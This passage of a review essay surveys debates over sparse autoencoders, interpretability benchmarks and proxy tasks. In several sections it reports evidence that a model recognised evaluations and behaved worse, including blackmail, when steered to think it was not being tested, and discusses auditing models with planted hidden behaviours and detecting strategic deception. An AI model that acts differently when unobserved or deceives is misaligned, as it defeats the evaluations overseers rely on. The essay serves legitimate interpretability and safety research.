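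People who worked on SAEs had doubts as well. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) pointed out that SAEs reconstructed activations badly. He estimated that inserting one of the best available SAEs at a single layer made a language model predict text only about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. He thought few people outside interpretability realised this, because papers reported the damage as an increase in loss, which made it look small. An increase of 0.5 is much worse when the loss starts at 1.5 than when it starts at 4.5.

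Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on TopK SAEs, basically agreed with Bushnaq. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that nobody knew how to evaluate the quality of an SAE, though he guessed that SAEs could be useful despite poor reconstruction. Such doubts could persist without changing anyone's plans, because no agreed test could confirm them.

### Google DeepMind's decision

AxBench and the study of SAEs on random networks came out in January 2025. In February, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) published the first version of their study of SAE probes on 113 tasks, and remarked that there were still "surprisingly few negative results" on whether SAEs help with practical tasks. On 26 March, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving fundamental research on SAEs lower priority.

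The team had reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious problems later, such as detecting a model that only pretends to be aligned, they should already make possible something that was hard to do without them. The researchers therefore looked for a task that other people cared about, that they could score objectively, and where they thought SAEs might have an advantage. They chose detecting harmful intent, and SAEs performed worse than linear probes.

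The team called this result "disheartening" but not enough on its own to make them change direction. Similar results elsewhere persuaded them; Smith and colleagues cited the 113-task study, AxBench and a study of unlearning by Farrell and colleagues. They found the lack of successes more worrying than any single failure. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find convincing cases where SAEs beat the baselines, and that the few clear wins mostly involved simple concepts or contrived settings. They also doubted that a model has one true set of concepts for an SAE to find.

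The announcement was more limited than its reputation suggests. Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, but they did not think SAEs useless and expected to keep using them, especially to explore puzzling behaviour in a model. They recommended less effort on improving reconstruction at a given sparsity and more on understanding why SAEs fail at practical tasks. They also wanted ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality with less compute. In their own new projects, they planned to compare models before and after further training, study models that others had trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering.

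### Anthropic's turn and the SAE work that continued

Anthropic changed direction in the same month, but towards a close relative of the SAE. Unlike an SAE, which rebuilds its own input, a transcoder takes the input of a model component, usually an MLP, and tries to predict the component's output:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ \|\text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}(x)\|_2^2\ \right] + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

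Here $\hat{y}(x)$ is the transcoder's prediction, built from a few active latents. These latents stand in for a step of the computation, so researchers can trace how latents at one layer affect those at the next. Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in March 2025, show these effects for a single prompt. Researchers used them to find that a model plans its rhymes.

AxBench is unlikely to have caused this shift. In 2024, other researchers had already proposed transcoders for interpretability, and Anthropic had published work on crosscoders, which extend the idea across several layers. DeepMind's reasons don't explain the shift either, because Smith and colleagues counted transcoders and crosscoders among the methods they did not expect to transform the field.

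SAE research continued at both laboratories. In December 2025, nine months after its announcement, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models. The SAEs use the Matryoshka loss, which Smith and colleagues had cited as encouraging in March because it reduced absorption. Anthropic still used SAEs in its February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Elsewhere, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) examined a weakness mentioned in the DeepMind post.

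In 2026, researchers began to examine the tests themselves. Korznikov and colleagues published their random baselines in February. In May, Chanin audited SAEBench, and Jørgensen and Hansen published a "partial rebuttal" of AxBench. Peng and colleagues argued at the machine-learning conference ICML that the negative results concern only concepts people already know. None of this work invalidates DeepMind's original reasons. The audit found faults in metrics that compare one SAE with another, whereas the team had relied on comparisons between SAEs and other methods, and prompting still beats SAEs in the rebuttal.

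### Did benchmarks cause the shift?

Potts thinks evidence had surprisingly little to do with the change in opinion about SAEs. By his account, most negative evaluations had little effect until influential people inside the SAE movement began to criticise the method. Opinion then changed abruptly and, he thinks, went too far, as if the limits of one tool had discredited a whole field. Potts has a stake in this history because he co-wrote one of the evaluations he considers neglected and helped develop DAS, a rival approach.

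The DeepMind post both supports and contradicts him. It cites AxBench as a reason, so at least one outside evaluation influenced insiders. But the other two studies it names came partly from insiders. Kantamneni and Engels worked in Nanda's stream of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and their paper's co-authors include Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who both signed the post. Arthur Conmy, another signatory, co-wrote the unlearning study. Of the four results behind the decision, counting the team's own, only AxBench came from people with no part in DeepMind's SAE research.

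AxBench was also the only one of the four designed as a benchmark. The others were experiments that compared SAEs with baselines on particular tasks, although SAEBench later used material from two of them. SAEBench, which also appeared in March 2025, gave researchers a reason to keep improving SAEs by showing that Matryoshka SAEs had made progress on problems that reconstruction error did not reveal.

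Several other explanations have little to do with either kind of test. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga writes that SAEs still explain only about 80% of the variance in activations, and that Lee Sharkey's group gave up on SAEs for theoretical reasons. The group had come to a different view of what concepts in a transformer are, and started to decompose the model's weights instead of its activations. Cost may also have contributed, since collections like GemmaScope are expensive to train, but Smith and colleagues mention the expense as something to reduce, not as a reason to stop.

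Counts of papers might help tell these explanations apart. The best available counts come from the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, which sorts its 138 studies by year and main topic.

| Year | SAE studies in the survey | Mainly about dictionary design |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 5 |
| 2025 | 53 | 12 |
| 2026, to 12 October | 66 | 10 |

The numbers show no collapse after March 2025. The share of studies about dictionary design fell from 28% in 2024 to 15% in 2026. Researchers may have taken DeepMind's advice to spend less time on reconstruction, but we would expect the same decline as any method matures and people begin to apply it. Eleven of the 2026 studies concern speech or images, compared with one in 2025.

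Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that their figures are "not a publication-growth curve". They searched mainly for work from 2024 to 2026 and chose studies for their relevance to language. They also date each study by the version they cite, so a 2024 preprint published at a conference in 2025 counts towards 2025. Some of the later studies may therefore have begun before opinion of SAEs changed. The survey doesn't count interpretability papers that use other methods, so SAEs could have become a smaller share of the field's research even as the number of SAE papers rose.

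No published count of citations or workshop topics seems to show how much benchmark results changed what researchers worked on. A useful count would track each method's monthly share of interpretability submissions, and whether authors who abandoned SAEs cited AxBench, the DeepMind post or something else. Without it, the best evidence is the reasons researchers gave at the time. DeepMind's reasons suggest that comparisons with baselines mattered more than newer methods. For Anthropic, the dates suggest the opposite.

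### Who builds benchmarks, and who can do without them

Seven of AxBench's eight authors were in Stanford's computer science department, and Potts recalls that the group built it in a few months on a very small budget. The training data for all 2,000 concepts cost less than $20, though running and judging the methods would have added to the total.

Such a group can use a benchmark to get attention. Potts observes that an unusual idea can get noticed by doing well on a shared test, and that without one, popular groups get attention whatever they do. He adds that Anthropic could easily make its own version of AxBench every week, but its ideas become influential without a score. He admits to some sour grapes about this. Golden Gate Claude supports his point, since it influenced the choice of research topics more than any benchmark result of 2024 did and did not include a comparison to prompting.

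Some insiders help build benchmarks rather than ignore them. Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, is an author of SAEBench. A benchmark also doesn't guarantee that people will compete on it, since the *MIB* competition received only four entries.

Small companies can also attract attention without a benchmark score. Cammarata, who works at the startup Goodfire, published his essay on 15 October 2026 without a leaderboard result to support it. MIT Technology Review published an article about it within days. In November, The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

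### The return to neurons

Cammarata argues that the field abandoned neurons by mistake. The most famous example of a polysemantic neuron, meaning one that responds to unrelated things, was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises the MIT Technology Review article, he now thinks it was responding to a V shape that both share. In language models, he finds that neurons come to detect new patterns related to their earlier ones during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw it respond only to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call it polysemantic.

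Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost no neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained it with later improvements in network architecture, keeping the model's size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. So superposition, at least as an unavoidable result of having too few neurons, is a poor explanation for why the original layer was hard to interpret. The result is weaker evidence about language models, which are built and trained differently.

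For language models, the essay relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The audit treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately. Roughly 90% of these sides had one main function, about 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% were not yet understood. The jump from 1.7% in 2023 does not measure progress, because the models, tools and criteria all changed. Cammarata himself thinks a single score for how "clean" a network is matters little, since it depends on the chosen thresholds. He had removed the number but restored it because early readers felt unanchored without one.

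In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only a few of its many MLP "experts" for each token. They kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in those experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The researchers also switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the damage they considered repairable.

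These results are real, but the tests are fairly easy. The 95% comes from a comparison with random text, where even a vague description can be enough. AxBench included hard negatives to catch this. Bushnaq's warning about SAEs also applies to the 2.9%, since a small rise in loss can be equivalent to undoing a large amount of training. These figures also don't show how SAE latents would do on the same tasks. *MIB* found that "neurons" beat SAE latents at isolating causal variables, but it used "neurons" to mean the entries of the activation passed between layers, not units inside an MLP.

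Other researchers had kept working on neurons throughout the SAE period. In October 2024, Choi, Huang and colleagues released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. The descriptions matched a human expert's on automated metrics. Two Goodfire researchers describe a shift from SAEs to the geometry of a model's activations in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, so Goodfire has not settled on neurons alone. One of the two, Tom McGrath, also co-wrote the neuron paper.

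Critics mostly think the claim is too big. In the article that *Media Monitor* summarises, Potts called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. He also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Cammarata agrees that some readers have gone too far, and concedes that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

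Two studies from late November bear on the claim more directly. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and promotes the word "John" for both. In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these represent something related to the fact.

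The other study, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), is less favourable. It repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needs per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, still well above the 7.8% that Goodfire reported for its one model. But because larger models have many more neurons, the number needed per token rises about twentyfold.

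## Does competing for scores lead toward or away from safety-relevant understanding?

Cammarata's essay on neurons attracted wide attention before other researchers had tested its claims on more models. Some people would see this as a reason for shared benchmarks, so that results count for more than reputation. Others think interpretability is too young for researchers to agree on what to measure. Google DeepMind's team would rather judge methods by practical tasks connected to safety.

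### The argument for benchmarks

Potts argues for shared tests because they let unknown groups get a hearing. He also warns that a field that waits until it matures to agree on tests may never agree on them. His example is linguistics, the field he started in. Noam Chomsky presented Minimalism in 1995 as a "program" rather than a theory, and after 30 years of intense study it is still a program.

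Potts concedes that benchmarks can lead people to refine old ideas instead of trying new ones. His remedy is to build benchmarks quickly and replace them often, which would keep any single one from defining progress for long. This is realistic if a small group can make AxBench in a few months.

Mueller and colleagues write that the results of *MIB* increase their confidence that the field has made real progress, because the benchmark clearly separates better methods from worse ones. Clear separation is weak evidence of progress, since a test of something unimportant could also produce it. Better evidence comes from two tasks they included because hardly anyone had studied them, to see whether earlier advances would hold up. The leading circuit method did carry over, though with larger errors on the harder science questions.

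### The argument for looking first

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (Anthropic, March 2024), Olah and Jermyn defend research that relies on close observation rather than scores. Biologists had to see cells before they could count them, and the counting came many decades later. Interpretability researchers still argue about whether "features" are the right thing to look for, so counting them may be premature.

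A single number also hides most of the data behind it. Olah and Jermyn's example is Anscombe's quartet, four sets of points that have the same averages, spread and correlation but look very different when plotted. They complain that researchers often define a metric, assert that it tracks the property they care about, then measure it carefully. Error bars show how precise the measurement is, but not whether the metric tracks that property. Anthropic's own team made this mistake with a new sparsity penalty for dictionary learning, when the summary statistics looked promising until someone examined the features.

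They also argue that scores are good for choosing between a few known explanations but don't suggest new ones. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear reactions, and no test of the listed candidates would have revealed the omission.

Olah and Jermyn propose judging qualitative results by the "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that neither chance nor the instrument could have produced it. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells qualify, even if he chose them from hundreds of uninteresting observations he never reported. But a striking pattern may not come from what the network learned. Olah and Jermyn point out that some saliency maps mostly reflect the structure of the original image. The tests on random networks exposed this problem in both saliency maps and SAEs, so even a striking observation needs a control.

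Furman objects to treating understanding as a competition for leaderboard scores. He argues that people who build more capable models can tolerate weak statistics because testing against a public score soon eliminates ideas that don't work. Interpretability has no such score for whether researchers understand a network's internals, so those who rely on equally weak statistics lack that safeguard.

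Furman cites a study in which researchers applied standard neuroscience methods to the 6502 microprocessor, whose design is fully known. The methods produced plausible explanations that missed how the chip works. This supports Furman's call for caution, but it also supports using tests whose answers are known in advance, because the failure was visible only because the design was known.

### Practical tasks with a distant goal

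In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind set out another approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They argue that a project should have a "North Star", a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, and a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. An auditing game, for example, is a proxy task for finding hidden aims in future systems. The team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would really make you believe you were closer to the goal.

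By this standard, the team thinks it wasted time on SAEs in 2024. It had measured progress mainly by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but when that error fell and was still substantial, nobody could say how the change affected what SAEs could do. The team learned more from tasks such as probing and unlearning.

Its main example of success comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it was much better than earlier models at recognising when it was being tested. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for test awareness from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did no better, despite years of work on using them to find cleaner directions.

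This example supports using practical tasks to check results more than using them to choose what to study. According to Google DeepMind, the work began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during research.

Others object to giving up on full understanding. Within days, Leo Gao replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that understanding mechanisms makes it much easier to tell what is going on, and that researchers have made plenty of progress towards simple, faithful circuits. Another critic wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Potts thinks four years was a very short trial for a goal that might take 40 years, or 400, though he agrees that smaller successes make more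 sense if the motive is safety.

Nanda's team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. They argue only that the field already has plenty because most researchers enjoy it, and they admit that this is hard to verify.

### Using interpretability to evaluate models

The 2026 position paper *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* considers when interpretability could itself be used to evaluate models. Two models can be equally accurate even though one reasons soundly and the other relies on shortcuts, and examining their internals could reveal the difference. The paper links each of its three standards to a use. Falsifiable claims about a fault let engineers test a repair, reproducible findings can expose bad reasoning behind correct answers, and predictive findings can suggest tests for failures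 not yet seen.

Its central example is a translation model that turns "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with the masculine "el doctor". Suppose a neuron triggers the masculine form, and in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. "Responds to doctors" and "responds to men" then describe the neuron equally well, and any score computed on such data would be the same for both. The first would mean that the model infers gender from profession, while the second may be harmless. Testing the neuron on sentences about female doctors or male nurses would distinguish the two descriptions.

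The argument depends on having methods that people can trust, and by the paper's ratings, none of the four families meets all three standards. For now, the argument is more useful for deciding how to score explanations than how to grade models. In particular, scoring explanations well requires test cases on which rival explanations make different predictions.

### Tuning to familiar tasks

A measure stops being reliable once people make it their target (Goodhart's law). Noise alone can have this effect. Suppose a team tries ten equally good versions of an SAE and publishes the one with the highest score. If the noise is normally distributed, the best of ten scores will be about 1.54 standard deviations too high on average. Chanin's repeated runs of TPP with 50 latents removed imply a standard deviation of about 0.021, so the team would report a score of about 0.127 instead of 0.094, an apparent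 improvement of a third that is due entirely to noise.

Scoring the winner again removes that error, but it doesn't help when a method exploits a peculiarity of the test. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on the benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

Some methods have done well in a familiar setting and much worse outside it. In one common test of explanations, researchers plant a hint in a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", and ask whether the model's answer depended on it. Hase and Potts found in 2026 that a method that gained 35 percentage points on such hints gained only 2 points on more general questions.

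In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap between planted and natural behaviour. They sampled 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An AI investigator then picked out unexpected behaviours and searched for their causes by editing the prompts.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining a script with a function called randomNum(max, min), and it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The parameter names caused the mistake, which appeared in 26 of 30 responses with the original names but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed them "a" and "b".

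Each such experiment shows whether a given edit changes the behaviour, so predictions can be checked against a known answer. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing the behaviour if it shifted how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was at most 15 points. They had Claude Opus 4.8 predict the answers from the conversation, with and without an interpretability tool. The tools tested were activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs, and none improved the predictions, although all had helped in auditing games.

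The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after an AI agent spent a night adjusting each tool's prompts and settings. The result is more credible because all four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, and three had worked on NLAs.

Planted behaviours may be easier because they leave something foreign in the activations, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the conversation. The tools nearly always showed both the cause and the behaviour, but seldom the connection between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the causal link appeared explicitly in the NLA text only 0.6% of the time.

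Private test sets like *MIB*'s partly address this problem, but putting new names in the same kind of sentence tests only a narrow form of generalisation. A stricter competition would freeze each method before choosing the tasks, then report how much its score drops from familiar tasks to new ones. Potts's idea of frequent benchmarks that take few resources would make this practical.

### Favouring concepts people already know

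Peng and colleagues complain that tests of known concepts give no credit for discovery. This complaint applies to AxBench and most of SAEBench. Google DeepMind broadly agrees with Peng and colleagues. It still considers SAEs powerful for unsupervised discovery, but recommends building a labelled dataset when researchers already know what they are looking for.

The usual defence is that nobody can mark an answer without knowing the correct one. Auditing games partly solve this problem because the builders know the answer and the investigators don't, but the builders can only plant faults they have thought of. Karvonen and colleagues avoid that limit by starting from ordinary conversations, although their investigator must recognise a behaviour as odd and find a prompt edit that explains it.

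A benchmark that scores interpretability tools on discovering explanations also needs a baseline for how well a model can guess those explanations without the tools. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which tools had suggested explanations of a model's behaviour. In one case, translated training data had made Claude Opus 4.6 reply in the wrong language. When they gave Opus a description of each behaviour without its cause, it could guess the tool's explanation all four times.

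This weakens the claim that the tools were necessary, but it doesn't show that the researchers would have thought of the explanations themselves. Whoever wrote the descriptions knew the answers and may have included helpful details. Opus's training data may also have covered some of the cases, such as the widely reported finding that models plan their rhymes.

A fairer test would collect guesses before anyone uses the tool, and allow the same number of guesses with and without it. Suppose guessing from behaviour finds five confirmed causes and the tool finds six, four of which are the same. The tool has contributed two discoveries, but a benchmark that counted all six would also credit it with the four found without it.

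### Rewarding control over explanation

Prompting won AxBench's original steering comparison, but it reveals nothing about a model's internals. The 2026 essay *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that a score for changing behaviour soon displaces a score for understanding it. Google DeepMind accepts part of this description. It classes the work on Sonnet 4.5 as a use of model internals rather than as interpretability, but counts it as a success because partial understanding was enough.

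Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, measured how closely the two kinds of score agree. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, then scored them with SAEBench's automated interpretation metric and AxBench's steering test. For every pair of SAEs, they asked whether the more interpretable one also steered better. Ignoring ties, Kendall's rank correlation is

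$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.30, which means the more interpretable SAE was better for steering in about 65% of the 4,005 pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs but was not distinguishable from zero at L0 values of 160 and above.

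Part of the overall correlation may come from how the tests were set up. The steering test appears to have used the descriptions from the interpretability test. If so, a wrong description would lower both scores.

Wang and colleagues then chose latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering by 53% over Arad and colleagues' output score, and the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, among the latents that steer best, which is stronger than the evidence allows. According to the paper's outline of the method, this correlation used the *gain* from choosing better latents, not the resulting steering score. An interpretable SAE that already steered well may have had less to gain.

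The strongest reply is that safety sometimes requires control. An engineer who can stop a model from acting on a dangerous goal has achieved something, even without a full explanation. But the Sonnet 4.5 experiment shows that successful control can be hard to interpret without understanding. The rise to 8% may mean that the model behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test, or that the steering vector contained something related to misalignment and directly caused the bad behaviour. Nanda's team doubts the second explanation but says researchers must check for it.

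Lindsey's team also found several vectors that completely stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests without making it more likely to blackmail. A benchmark that scored only whether the model stopped mentioning tests would rate all these vectors as equally good. Researchers could instead state in advance which behaviours a vector should change and which it should leave alone, and lose points for either kind of error. *RAVEL* already does this for facts about cities, and the same approach could apply to behaviour, with unrelated vectors of the same strength as a control.

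### Relying on small, old models

Training SAEs takes a lot of compute, so researchers tend to study models that already have them. AxBench, SAEBench, the 113 probing tasks and SteerScope all used Google's Gemma-2 models from 2024. Their results could agree because of something peculiar to Gemma-2, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used different models.

Circuit researchers favour an even older model, GPT-2 Small, released in 2019. Mueller and colleagues found that it answered 92% of their indirect-object questions correctly, but no more than 10% on any other task in *MIB*. They warn that it may use qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models. Google DeepMind does not consider tiny language models a generally useful setting, because their quirks may not carry over to leading models. It says the same of models with planted behaviours, and holds projects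 on either to a higher standard. Long reasoning and tool use also create problems that do not arise when GPT-2 gives a one-word answer.

Small models have advantages. University groups can afford them, and everyone can compare methods on the same public SAEs. A failure on a small model can also be informative. The tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested did not help on Qwen3-8B, on the larger Gemma-3-27B or on a reasoning model, so in this case testing only the smallest model would have led to the same conclusion.

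Nobody can know whether a particular method's results hold on larger models without trying it on them. In the SAEs that Wang and colleagues studied, the correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.46 on Qwen-2.5-3B but 0.22 on Gemma-2-2B, even though the two models are similar in size. A better leaderboard would show scores for several sizes within one model family and for at least one recent model. If a method's lead over simple baselines shrinks as models grow, its average score overstates its value for the systems that matter most to safety.

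### What a safety-relevant score would have to predict

For safety, the most important thing an interpretability method can do is find a serious flaw that nobody planted or suspected in a new model. A useful benchmark should rank methods roughly by how well they do this without raising too many false alarms about harmless models. No published study seems to have tested whether any benchmark ranks methods this way.

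The most relevant results are discouraging but indirect. Wang and colleagues compared one benchmark with another, not with success in practice. Sheshadri and colleagues found a tool-to-agent gap, which is closer to practice, but all their models had planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues used natural behaviours, but they tested only three tools and the tools' success did not vary, so no correlation with success could be calculated.

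Even when behaviours are planted, the answer key can be wrong. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models before using them. Each model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than ordinary Qwen3-14B, with the 95% confidence interval for the difference entirely above 20 percentage points.

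Only seven models passed this strict check, and the comparison suggests that they were the smaller Qwen versions, not the Llama models behind AuditBench's main results. Failing the check doesn't mean the behaviour is absent, but a benchmark that includes models that fail it may mark an investigator wrong for missing something that rarely happens.

Predicting behaviour is a natural alternative to finding flaws as a test, but one critic of Furman remarked that people can already predict what a network will do by running it. Karvonen and colleagues concede that anyone could answer their questions by editing the prompt and sampling again. They defend these questions as practice for ones that nobody can check this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it was aware, without saying so, that it was being tested. This defence holds only if tools that fail on the easier questions also fail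 on the harder ones, which nobody has shown.

A model can also become good at prediction without anyone learning about its internals. In another experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how prompt edits would affect their own behaviour. Each model's predictions improved greatly, but a different model trained on the same examples did just as well. The models had learned general patterns in the target model's behaviour and showed no sign of special access to their own workings. A predictive score for an interpretability tool should therefore measure only how much the tool improves a predictor already trained on many past cases.

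Proxy tasks can also lose their value as models change. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of the pragmatic vision, supports the vision's general direction but objects that it doesn't explain how researchers would notice when a task had stopped tracking its goal. Nanda's team recommends that researchers regularly try to find fault with their own proxies. Researchers could also check directly by comparing benchmark rankings with the results of real audits, and repeating the comparison for each new generation of models.

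One way to do this would be to rank a set of tools on a benchmark and fix their settings before a new model comes out. Separate teams would then audit the model, each with one tool, and record their findings. As users and developers discovered flaws over the following months, researchers could count how many each team had already found. The study would need many tools, because with 13, the number of configurations in AuditBench, a rank correlation would have to exceed about 0.55 to be unlikely to arise by chance. A single model may also have too few confirmed flaws to separate the tools, so the study would probably have to cover several releases.
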